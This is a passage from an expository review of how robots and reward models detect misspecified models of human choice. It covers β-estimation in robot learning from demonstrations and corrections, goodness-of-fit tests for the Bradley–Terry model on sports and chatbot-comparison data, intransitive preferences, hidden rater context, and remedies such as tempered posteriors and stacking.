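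In the second test, participants kept the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. It spread its belief over all the objectives and gave the lowest values of β the highest probability, as the researchers had hoped.

The third test used the same instruction with a different starting position. For some people, the route that avoided their body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a shorter route that did not avoid the laptop, and β stayed low. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it still somewhat favored the laptop objective, but with less confidence than in the first test.

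As with the peanut shopper, a wrong hypothesis explained the behaviour well, so β did not reveal the mistake. Demonstrations in which avoiding the person means passing close to the laptop would reveal it, but someone has to arrange for the robot to see them.

In the fourth test, participants kept the cup close to the table, an objective on the robot's list. The robot's feature for this objective added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the best movement drops the cup almost to the tabletop at once and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which is smoother and more natural. A single demonstration therefore gave no clear answer, even though the objective was on the list. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the objective with a reasonably high β.

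The robot's low β in the fourth test was wrong in one sense, because the robot had a feature for what people were trying to do. But that feature's formula didn't quite match what they understood by "close to the table", so the low β also reflected a real fault in the model.

### Single pushes

To study corrections, the researchers recruited 12 more people. Each pushed the arm once as it carried a cup, after being told to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during this study. Afterwards the researchers computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about different subsets of these features, so they could treat the same push as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another.

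β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes, with F(1, 521) = 9.91 and p = 0.0017. Unexplained pushes had values close to zero, while explained ones had a higher average and a much wider range. The unexplained pushes also changed features the robot did know about by appreciable amounts, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

The low p-value shows that the difference is unlikely to be chance, but not that β̂ sorts pushes accurately. By the standard conversion, F / (F + 521), whether a push was explained accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂. This may understate how useful β̂ is, because the explained values are widely spread. A designer would want to know how often the robot wrongly ignores explained pushes and wrongly learns from unexplained ones, but the average difference doesn't provide either number.

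### A live test with 12 users

The 2018 paper also reports a study in which the robot learned while people corrected it. The twelve participants were aged 18 to 30. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had a feature for the problem in one task of each pair but not in the other. Each participant did every task with two versions of the robot, one that learned fully from every push and one that used β̂ to decide how much to learn.

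Before each task, the researchers showed participants the robot's faulty movement and the correct movement to teach it. The researchers could then measure regret, defined here as the difference between the features of the robot's actual movement and those of the correct one.

When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001) and less movement in the robot's weights (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). In one example from the 2020 paper, a person kept pushing the robot to hold a mug upright, and the version that learned from every push repeatedly changed how much weight it gave to the distance to the table.

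The participants' survey answers were more mixed.

| What participants rated | Difference between the two versions |
|---|---|
| Whether the robot completed the task as they wanted | Not significant (p = 0.348) |
| Whether the robot understood what they wanted | Not significant (p = 0.46) |
| Whether the robot learned things they had not intended | Significantly better with estimated β (p = 0.0046) |

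The last result has an F of 9.15 on 1 and 7 degrees of freedom, which would actually give a p-value of about 0.02, still below the usual threshold.

The researchers had predicted that people would notice no difference on tasks the robot could understand, and took the two null results as support. Twelve people are too few to show no difference. But the pattern makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids doing the wrong thing but doesn't find out what the person wanted. If the person wants the cup upright and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, the cup will still be tilted.

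The study was also a fairly easy test of the detector. Height and angle were two of the three features that people had corrected in the labelled pushes, and the researchers used the same kind of arm and a similar task. The study shows that the detector works on pushes from new people, but not that it would recognise a push about something else, such as noise or speed.

### What a low β can mean

A low β has at least three possible causes. The person may be clumsy or indifferent, the robot's list of objectives may omit the one she cares about, or people may not follow the Boltzmann rule. Bobu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their method can't separate the last two. Alice's procrastination, for example, could produce a low β even if the robot's list included what she wanted.

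These causes need different responses. More demonstrations would help with clumsiness, as they did when people lowered the cup gradually. They wouldn't supply a missing objective, although they might make its absence more obvious.

A high β can also mislead, and this gets worse as the list of possible objectives grows. The experiments used only a few features, so a push about something else often looked inefficient. With thousands of possible objectives, one will often explain a single push well by accident. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and propose collecting more inputs in more varied situations, since a wrong objective that explains one input is unlikely to explain them all.

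### What has followed

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows most clearly that β adds something to the posterior. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while the robot guesses her goal and helps her reach it. The researchers simulated a person steering efficiently towards a goal the robot didn't know about. Both of the goals it did know explained her path badly, but one was slightly better than the other, and the robot's belief in that goal quickly went to 1. A robot that offered help in proportion to its belief would have taken all control away from her.

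Zurek and colleagues estimated a separate β for each goal. They added the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best way to finish it, then compared the total with the cost of the best path from the start. Both values of β stayed low throughout, so a robot that relied on them would have left her in control. The separate values showed the poor fit that the posterior had hidden. The paper also notes the opposite error, that a very noisy operator heading for a known goal can seem to be doing something new.

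In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when its β falls below a threshold.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a different gap in what people teach. In one example, a person demonstrating how to carry a coffee cup concentrates on keeping it upright. She passes a laptop at varying distances, even though she cares about the laptop too. The robot has a feature for distance from the laptop, so nothing is missing from its list of features, but it can learn little from her demonstrations about how much that feature matters.

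A single β can't represent this, because she was careful about one feature and careless about another. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. The behaviour then depends on the product of each feature's weight and its β, which brings back the ambiguity that fixing the length of θ had removed. A product near zero could mean she doesn't care about the laptop or she wasn't paying attention to it, and no number of similar demonstrations can separate the two.

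Their robot looks instead for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If the cup's tilt stays within two degrees but its distance from the laptop ranges from 20 to 80 centimetres, she was probably attending only to the tilt. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate movements that do or don't take each feature into account and record how much that feature varies in each case. Once the robot has found the neglected features, it tells her which ones it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

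*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), a follow-up, replaces the extra demonstrations with questions. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the person to choose between pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features. In simulations with few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than the standard way of choosing questions. In a user study, the new starting belief and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the inferred reward significantly.

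Both methods assume that the list of candidate features is good enough. A robot using them can detect that it knows too little about the laptop, but not that its list is missing a feature for the laptop. The older method identifies what went wrong less precisely, but it can respond to a concern that nobody put on the list.

### Checking, or updating in a larger model?

With demonstrations, every step up to the final belief is ordinary updating. The robot has added combinations with a low β to its hypothesis space, and these work much like the coin reasoner's "none of the above" hypothesis. Under these combinations, the person acts almost at random, which gives them a definite likelihood, so Bayes' rule can compare them with the rest. But they can gain probability only relative to hypotheses that explain the person's behavior worse than random choice does. This is why the belief moved to β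 = 0 after 20 D's, even though random choice was also a terrible explanation.

Designers go beyond updating when they interpret the result. Bobu and colleagues treat a β near zero as evidence that the robot's list is incomplete. Taken literally, it means that the person is choosing at random, but they don't believe that of someone who carefully carries a cup around her own body. They also set the threshold at which the robot raises an alarm. They play the same role as the scientist in Gelman and Shalizi's principal–agent problem.

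The method for live corrections is closer to model checking. β̂ is in effect a test statistic for wasted effort. But the robot compares β̂ with its values for two groups of labelled pushes, so it needs examples of pushes it can't explain. Such examples are hard to collect when the pushes are motivated by concerns that nobody has thought of.

A check in the usual sense would need only the explained pushes. The robot would estimate how often an explained push wastes at least as much effort as the current one, and raise an alarm if that was, say, less than 5% of the time. The designer would then know roughly how often the robot ignores a push it should have learned from. But explained pushes also varied widely in β̂, so the check might miss many unexplained ones.

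After estimating β, a robot could also run a predictive check to look for patterns in the behaviour it had attributed to noise. Its model would pass the check if a person chose evenly among A, B and D, which would suggest that she is indifferent or careless. If she chose D every time, the model would fail, and the robot would have a reason to look for an objective that isn't among its hypotheses.

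## Testing models of human choice on preference data

A robot that people have pushed only a few times has little data to check its assumptions about how people choose. Companies that train language models collect very large numbers of comparisons, and sports leagues and psychologists have comparison data too. With that much data, researchers can test the choice rule itself. The Bradley–Terry model is the obvious one to test because it is the standard way to turn comparisons into a reward function.

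### What the Bradley–Terry model forbids

Log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model are differences between scores, so they add up: s(a) − s(c) is the sum of s(a) − s(b) and s(b) − s(c). Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so

odds of a over c = (odds of a over b) × (odds of b over c)

Suppose a beats b 70% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time. Each result is odds of 7 to 3. Under the model these odds multiply to 49 to 9, so a should beat c 84.5% of the time, and no scores that fit the first two results give a different figure. If a actually beats c 75% of the time, the model is wrong, even though it predicts the right favourite in all three pairs.

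The same rule has a form that treats the three options alike:

P(a beats b) × P(b beats c) × P(c beats a) = P(b beats a) × P(c beats b) × P(a beats c)

The left side is the probability that one round of three comparisons forms a circle, and the right side is the probability of the reverse circle. With the figures above, both are 7.6%, so a person who fits the model perfectly will still answer in a circle about 15% of the time. One circular round therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong. The model requires only that the two directions be equally likely.

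With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but only n − 1 free score differences, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent constraints. That is one constraint for three options and 190 for 21. If the comparisons contain no loops, there are no constraints. Training data for language models often contain just two responses to each prompt, and whatever the win rate between them, some difference in score will match it. To test the model, developers need comparisons among three or more responses to the same prompt, or an extra assumption about how scores for different prompts are related.

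### Everyone obeys the model and the pool does not

Suppose half the people in a survey have clear preferences among a, b and c, and the other half don't care.

| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with clear preferences | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| People who don't care | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone pooled | 70% | 70% | 74.4% |
| Best Bradley–Terry fit to the pool | 65.7% | 65.7% | 78.6% |

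Each group fits the model exactly. In the first, the odds are 9 to 1 for two of the pairs, which multiply to 81 to 1, or 98.8%, for the third. If the pooled data also fit the model, the figure in the last column would be 84.5%, but it is 74.4%. Assuming equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit to the pooled data is off by about four percentage points on all three pairs.

Measuring only accuracy would miss this failure. The fitted model correctly ranks a above b above c. If it always predicts the option it ranks highest, it is right 71.5% of the time, and no program that sees only the options can do better. If a developer reports how often a reward function picks the response that people preferred, this failure does not change that number.

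A predictive check that counts wins would miss this failure too, because at the best fit each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Such a check passes whatever the data are, just as the check on the number of heads did for the streaky coin. The test statistic has to involve a loop. Even then, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this failure about 80% of the time with 300 comparisons of each pair, but only about a fifth of the time with 50.

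### Testing every loop at once

One loop is easy to check by hand, but 21 options have 1,330 loops of three, and they overlap. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, built a single test for all of them. (Luce's name is there because he derived the same formula from an axiom about choice. The skill scores in this version are the exponentials of the scores used above.)

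The null hypothesis is that some set of skill scores reproduces the probability of every outcome. The alternative is that even the closest set misses by at least a stated distance, which is roughly the typical error in the probability for a pair. The calculation squares the error for each pair, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by n. The test covers only the pairs that someone has compared, since any result is possible for the others.

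Finding the closest set of scores directly is awkward, so Makur and Singh use a random walk. Imagine a fickle fan who picks an opponent of their team at random, watches a match, and switches sides if the opponent wins. Over many matches the fan spends a share πᵢ of the time supporting team i. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these shares are proportional to the teams' skill, and every pair satisfies

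P(j beats i) × (πᵢ + πⱼ) = πⱼ

The test adds up the squared deviations from this equation. Makur and Singh proved that the total is within constant factors of the true distance, as long as no outcome is close to certain and the comparisons connect the teams well enough.

The square of an observed proportion overestimates the square of the true probability on average, because random error inflates it. If a fair coin is tossed twice, the squared proportion of heads averages 0.375, but the square of the true probability is 0.25. The test corrects for this by replacing Z²/k² with Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), where Z is the number of wins in k comparisons. For the two tosses, this averages exactly 0.25. The correction requires at least two comparisons of each pair.

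The smallest distance that the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of options and k is the number of comparisons per pair, so quadrupling either one halves it. More options help because each new one forms loops with all the old ones. When every pair has been compared, no other test can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. For large n, a random selection of the pairs is enough, and the total number of comparisons then grows like kn log n.

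The theory doesn't supply the constants, so the threshold comes from simulation. One way is to draw many sets of random skill scores, simulate as many comparisons from each as there are in the real data, and take the value of the statistic that only 5% of the simulations exceed. This is close to Box's prior predictive check. The other way is to shuffle the real data. Suppose India beat Australia, Australia beat England and England beat India. Under the model this circle is exactly as likely as its reverse, so the program can swap one for the other. It makes many such swaps, also shuffles home and away results, and recomputes the statistic for each shuffled dataset. In simulations where the model was true, the two thresholds agreed closely.

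### Other choice rules

The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model is one choice among many. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extended the approach to any model of the form

P(i preferred to j) = F(wᵢ − wⱼ)

where w is an option's hidden utility and F is a suitable curve that the analyst fixes in advance. The logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model. A bell curve's cumulative distribution gives the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.

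Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model are very hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. When a beats b and b beats c 70% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that a beats c 85.3% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 84.5%. The models are easier to distinguish at the extremes. With 90% in both pairs, Thurstone's model predicts 99.5% and Bradley–Terry 98.8%, so c beats a more than twice as often under Bradley–Terry. If one model fits data in the ordinary range badly, the other usually will too, so switching between them won't help.

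The newer test estimates the utilities from half of the comparisons and computes the statistic on the other half, which avoids using the data twice. The theory relies on this split, but in a simulation the version without it made fewer errors in total. That version's threshold came from simulations that also used the data twice, so it already accounted for the effect of doing so. Makur and Singh also derived limits on the error rates that hold however often the analyst checks the results, so she can keep collecting comparisons and stop when the evidence is clear.

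### Cricket, football and chatbots

Makur and Singh first applied their test to one-day international cricket from 1999 to 2017, using the eight teams that had played one another most. The test rejected the Bradley–Terry model for most of the periods they tried. They attributed this partly to home advantage, which was clear in the win rates. The model gives each team the same score wherever it plays, so it can't account for home advantage.

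The model did better on American football, where it fitted data on fifteen National Football League teams well over a few seasons but failed over longer periods, presumably because teams get better and worse. The 2025 test showed the same pattern for twelve basketball teams with both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

All of these failures can occur without a circle in which each team tends to beat the next. For example, cricket teams could have a clear order of merit and still play better at home. As Mayo pointed out about model checks in general, a failed test shows that something is wrong but not what it is.

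The result closest to preference learning comes from the LMSYS leaderboard, where people see two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Makur and Singh tested groups of 5 to 21 chatbots, choosing those with the most comparisons, and repeated the test with many random divisions of the data. The statistic was above the threshold in about 10% of the divisions for small groups and about 60% for the group of 21. Makur and Singh conclude that the models accurately describe a group of about nine chatbots, and suggest that a leaderboard with several tiers could use groups of that size.

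There is another reading. A larger group also makes the test more sensitive, so the share of failures would rise even if the typical error stayed the same. Makur and Singh give 0.75 × n/k as a rough threshold when every pair has been compared. If the typical error in a pair's probability is e, the statistic is about n(n − 1)e² or a little more, so it reaches the threshold at about

e = √( 0.75 / ((n − 1) × k) )

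The tests used at most 200 comparisons per pair of chatbots. With 200, an error of 2.2 percentage points is enough for a model to fail when there are nine chatbots, and 1.4 points is enough when there are 21. A model that is off by 1.8 points on every pair could therefore pass with nine chatbots and fail with 21. With only 50 comparisons per pair, the error needed to fail with 21 chatbots would be 2.7 points.

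So the chatbot data probably do violate the model's assumptions, but perhaps not by much. An error of two points hardly matters to someone who wants to know which chatbot is better. A completeness score would help here. The test also doesn't identify the cause of the misfit. Because it uses the order of the answers, a tendency to favour the first one would count against the model in the same way as home advantage. Differences between users would also count against it.

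A small departure from the Bradley–Terry model can still change a ranking. Makur and Singh compared ranking options by the random walk's shares with ranking them by Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against all the others. The two rankings agree when the model is true. But in some cases a departure of around 1/√n is enough to reverse two options, and this is about the smallest departure that any test can detect with a fixed number of comparisons per pair. Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood instead avoids this problem if every pair has equally many comparisons. It then always gives the Borda order, because the fit matches each option's number of wins.

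### Do people really choose in circles?

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the best-known evidence that people's preferences can form a cycle. He offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chances as shaded areas on a disc, where neighbouring gambles look almost the same. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbours and take the larger prize, but to take the safer gamble when comparing the first and last, where the difference is easy to see. Someone who does both prefers each gamble to the next one in the set, and the last one to the first.

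Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who had shown some sign of this pattern. Each of them then made every choice 20 times, and most produced the circular preferences he had predicted. Because he selected them, the experiment can't show how common such people are. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne also found in 1985 that Tversky's statistical test had used the wrong reference distribution. With the right one, only one participant's departure from transitivity was significant.

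A circle of preferences is hard to establish from 20 repetitions of each choice. Suppose someone chooses a over b 14 times out of 20, b over c 14 times, and c over a 14 times. There is no circle if even one of the three true probabilities is 50% or less, and a probability of exactly 50% produces 14 or more out of 20 about 5.8% of the time.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Tversky had tested weak stochastic transitivity, the rule that if a person usually chooses a over b and usually chooses b over c, she must choose a over c at least half the time. A person can break this rule without ever having circular preferences. Suppose her taste varies, so that she ranks the options a, b, c on a third of days, b, c, a on another third, and c, a, b on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, yet she chooses a over b, b over c, and c over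 a two thirds of the time each.

Regenwetter and his colleagues therefore asked whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. For every three options, this requires

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

and for up to five options these inequalities are all that it requires. The varying taste just described gives exactly 1. A circle of 80% choices gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, which no mixture can produce. They reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the data sets collected to show intransitive choice were consistent with transitive preferences.

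This shows that three claims people often confuse are separate. A person may violate the Bradley–Terry model while always having a clear order of preference, and may violate weak stochastic transitivity while holding a transitive ranking at every moment. Only a violation of the mixture condition rules out every account in which she holds a transitive ranking at each moment, and the evidence for such violations is much thinner than Tversky's fame suggests. That doesn't prove people are transitive, because the mixture condition is easy to meet with three options, where two thirds of all possible combinations of probabilities satisfy it, though it is much stricter with five.

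Posterior predictive checks also work for such axioms. *A Bayesian approach to testing decision making axioms* (Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson, 2005) expresses an axiom as a set of inequalities between choice probabilities, puts a prior only on the combinations of probabilities that obey it, and checks the fitted model against the observed choices. In the example of 14 choices out of 20, the axiom forces at least one of the three probabilities to be 50% or below, and the check measures how much this worsens the fit. Because the same data are used to fit the model and to check it, a pass is weaker evidence for the axiom than a failure is against it.

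### Differences between raters that the data leave out

Language models are trained on choices from many raters instead of one person with changing moods, but the mathematics is the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice and is missing from the data, such as the rater's income, politics or instructions. They proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, which isn't the same as ranking them by how much people value them on average.

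Suppose 60% of people like response A better than response B by 2 units of reward, and 40% like B better than A by 5 units. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second almost never does. Pooled together, they choose A 53% of the time, so a fitted reward function puts A first. The average reward is 0.8 units higher for B. (This assumes that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences, which many economists doubt.)

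The model failed to fit the choices of the earlier pool of people, but it still ranked the options correctly. Here the ranking is wrong by the standard of average reward, and a goodness-of-fit test would not detect the error. The model fits perfectly because preferences between two options cannot form a loop.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on comparisons published by Anthropic, in which some raters judged how helpful a response was and others how harmless it was. A reward function trained on both sets has no information about which instructions each rater had. Their method estimates a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score, and a wide spread may mean that raters are applying different standards. A cautious system can then evaluate each response by the low end of its spread. In their tests, this made the reward function less likely to favour harmful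 answers to prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

The width of the spread still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, because pairwise data can't determine what kinds of rater there are. Suppose half the people in one population rank the options a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. In a second population, half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair. If each comparison comes from a different person, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations, although everyone in the first puts b in the middle and everyone in the second puts a there. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) credit Qin and colleagues with the general result in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, and say that identifying the types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses. Recording which comparisons came from the same person would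 also separate these two populations, since three answers from one consistent person amount to a ranking.

Disagreement between raters is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose two randomly chosen raters agree on 73% of comparisons. They might have identical tastes and each pick the response they prefer 84% of the time. Or they might never make a mistake, with 84% of people preferring one response and 16% the other. Asking the same raters the same questions again would distinguish these cases, since they would repeat their earlier answers 73% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

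### Reward models that allow circles

Several recent methods drop the requirement that each response have a single score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, model the log-odds of preferring response i to response j as

r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

The first part is an ordinary difference in scores. The second part gives each response a list of numbers v and uses the matrix W to combine two responses' lists into a number whose sign reverses when the responses are swapped. This part can represent rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. An earlier model had only the second part. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed length of v, some cycles are so complicated that the earlier model can't represent both the cycle and a response that beats everything in it. A model with both parts can represent such a response by giving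 it a large enough score.

They rely on a theorem that any such table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The cyclic part can be nonzero even when nobody has circular preferences. In the pool where half the people had clear preferences and half didn't care, the log-odds are 0.85 for a over b, 0.85 for b over c and 1.07 for a over c. Averaging each option's log-odds over all three options, counting zero against itself, gives scores of 0.64 for a, 0 for b and −0.64 for c. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the log-odds leaves 0.21 in favour of a over b, b over c, and c over a, which is a cycle. Yet nobody in the pool has circular preferences, and the pool as a whole prefers a to b, b to c and a to c. A cyclic part in a fitted model shows that the data break the loop rule, which can happen simply because some people have stronger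 preferences than others.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure the cyclic part of preferences by the largest error left by the best fit that gives each output its own score. For the pool, this error is 0.21. They use pairwise preferences to define a random process that moves repeatedly from one output to others that people tend to prefer. When the measure is small, the first step of this process gives almost the same result as ordinary RLHF with each output's average preference as its reward, and the second step makes most of the correction for cyclic preferences. Whether this process is worth using instead of ordinary RLHF therefore depends on how large the cyclic part is in real human comparisons.

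Advocates of these methods mostly take that for granted. Huang and colleagues write that human preferences often run in circles, and cite Tversky's experiment among their evidence. Raheja and Pochhi list circles as one way people violate the Bradley–Terry model, and cite a method for coping with them. Huang and colleagues do report better results than the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward functions, including a gain of 1.23% with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. But a more flexible model may predict better for many reasons besides capturing circles. They single out the gain on ties, where several answers are equally acceptable rather than preferred in a circle.

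The chatbot comparisons depart from the Bradley–Terry model by a modest, measured amount, and the cause is unknown. The mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings is a real case of hidden context, since the raters had different instructions. It is still an assumption that raters of language models have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Testing it would require having the same raters compare the same three responses many times and applying something like the mixture condition to their choices.

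### Using a flexible predictor to find the fault

A goodness-of-fit test can show that a model fails, but not where. In a big data set, the cases with the largest errors are mostly flukes, so looking at them is unlikely to help find the problem. Suppose people are evenly divided on each of 10,000 dilemmas, and 20 people answer each one. By chance alone, about four dilemmas will show a split of 18 to 2 or wider, and an analyst who studied those four would find nothing to explain.

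In *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) proposed a four-step procedure that compares the simple model with a flexible predictor instead of with the raw answers.

1. Train a flexible predictor, such as a neural network, on all the data.
2. Fit the simple model that the researcher wants to understand.
3. Find the cases where the two predictions differ most.
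4. Work out what those cases have in common, add it to the simple model, and repeat.

The neural network learns from similar dilemmas as well as from the 20 answers to the one in question, so it smooths out most of the flukes. A large gap between its prediction and the simple model's is therefore more likely to reflect something the simple model should have predicted. The "regret" in the name is this avoidable error. The network serves the same purpose as the lookup table for the lotteries in the work on completeness, but it also identifies particular cases where the simple model probably falls short.

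Agrawal and colleagues applied this to part of the Moral Machine data, about 40 million decisions by people who said whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Their simple model, which was related to the Boltzmann rule, gave each kind of character a value, added up the values on each side, and turned the difference into a probability. Comparing it with the network led them to add moral principles about differences between the two groups, such as age or sex, which improved predictions. The comparison also led them to three more specific patterns. People discounted the lives of criminals in a way that simple addition didn't capture, treated children as less responsible than adults for being in the wrong place, and weighed responsibility asymmetrically. The researchers then confirmed these patterns in new experiments, which is the right safeguard for patterns found by searching.

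The predictor doesn't have to be trained from scratch for each question. Binz, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by adapting a large language model to more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In one of the experiments, people chose between two products using ratings from experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this rule predicted less well than Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and found that people sometimes followed the most reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the tie-break with a weighted mixture of counting ratings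 and following the most reliable expert. The new model predicted about as well as Centaur and was still simple enough to understand.

The method is limited by the predictor, which can learn only from what the data record. Given enough comparisons from the mixed pool, a neural network would learn the true win rates. An analyst would then see that the best Bradley–Terry fit is about four percentage points too low for a over b and for b over c, and about four too high for a over c. She could infer that the preference for a over c is weaker than the loop rule requires, but not that half the people don't care, because the network can't learn that without some record of who made each choice.

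## What to do when no hypothesis is adequate

A failed check does not supply a better model. An analyst who finds only 20 switches in 100 tosses knows that the tosses aren't independent. She can then build a larger model, let the data move her conclusions less, or combine the models she already has. A robot that can't explain a person's push has similar choices, and it can also ask the person what she meant.

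### Enlarging the model

If the misfit has a recognisable pattern, the obvious response is to extend the model to cover it. For the streaky coin, this meant adding a probability of repeating the last result. When that probability is 0.5, the larger model behaves like a fair coin, so it still includes the old hypothesis. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) say they would ideally build a larger model that contains the existing ones as special cases, but that this can take considerable thought and computing.

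### Weakening the update

An analyst who can't find a better model can make Bayes' rule respond less strongly to the data, by raising every likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

weakened posterior of h = P(D | h)^η × P(h) / ( sum of the same product over all the hypotheses )

With η at 1, this is ordinary updating. With η at 0, the posterior stays equal to the prior and the reasoner learns nothing.

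The fair coin landed heads 5,050 times in 10,000 tosses, and the only hypotheses are that its chance of heads is 0.25 or 0.75. The ordinary odds for 0.75 are 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. Setting η to 0.01 reduces them to 3 to 1 and lowers the predicted chance of heads on the next toss from 0.75 to 0.625, which is still wrong but closer to the true 0.5.

Weakening the update can also make a prediction worse. For the coin that landed heads 90 times in 100, an η of 0.1 reduces the odds for 0.7 over 0.5 from 86 billion to about 12 to 1. The reasoner is less overconfident, but giving less weight to the data also lowers the predicted chance of heads from 0.7 to 0.685, further from the observed frequency of 0.9.

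Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a case where weakening helps a great deal. Each simulated data point had a 50% chance of having its outcome and all its variables set to exactly zero. Otherwise, the outcome was a tenth of the sum of the first four variables, plus bell-curve noise. The reasoner chose among regressions that used from none to all of the 50 variables, and every regression assumed the same amount of noise at every point. One of these regressions had the correct formula, and only its assumption about noise was wrong. The zero points looked harmless because they lay exactly on the correct line.

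Ordinary updating nevertheless favoured regressions with too many variables. Over the first 100 or so observations, its squared error was about three times that of the best regression on the list. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the list included regressions with up to 100 variables. When the noise assumption was correct, the additional regressions did no harm. So adding hypotheses can make a model worse if they share its faulty assumption.

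The problem arises because Bayesian predictions blend hypotheses. The needlessly complicated regressions roughly agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, so their blended prediction is narrow where the data have no noise and wide where the data are very noisy. No single regression on the list has this property. Bayes' rule favors the blend because it gives the data a high probability, even though its best guess at the outcome is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary updating is fine for someone who cares only about the probability given to the data.

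A procedure called SafeBayes chooses η. For each of a range of values, it goes through the data in order, predicting each point with the weakened posterior from the earlier points. It scores the hypotheses individually and averages their scores, because a blend of hypotheses can predict well even when its components predict badly. Then it picks the η with the best total. SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the noise assumption was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. Choosing η by a standard Bayesian method failed badly.

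Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they designed the data to cause trouble, and say that further study is needed to determine whether real data behave this way. When they gave the zero points a little spread, the effect was smaller but persisted. The hypotheses in their design also included one worth finding. Weakening the update protects a reasoner from settling on the wrong hypothesis too soon, but it can't add the right hypothesis to a set that lacks it.

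### Combining the models

The analyst can also use stacking, the alternative to Bayesian model averaging mentioned earlier. With n observations, Yao and colleagues choose non-negative weights w₁, w₂ and so on, summing to 1, that maximise

(1/n) × sum over observations i of log( w₁ × P(yᵢ | the other data, model 1) + w₂ × P(yᵢ | the other data, model 2) + … )

Because each model has to predict an observation from all the others, it gets no credit for having memorised that observation.

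In one simulation, the data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4 with a variance of 1. The eight candidates are bell curves with the same variance, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, Bayes' rule puts all its weight on the curve centred on 3. Stacking mixes neighbouring curves and predicts better, except in very small samples. Adding more copies of the curve centred on 4 does not affect stacking, whereas Bayes' rule gives that curve more weight with every copy.

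But any mixture of these curves with an average of 3.4 has a variance of at least 1.24, so no choice of weights gives the true distribution. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats the general point that a weighted combination can't reproduce data that arose in some other way. In another simulation, the outcome depended on 15 variables, and each of the 15 candidate regressions used only one of them. Stacking did better than the other ways of combining these regressions, but it averages their predictions, and the outcome depended on the sum of the variables' effects. A single regression with all 15 variables would add up those effects.

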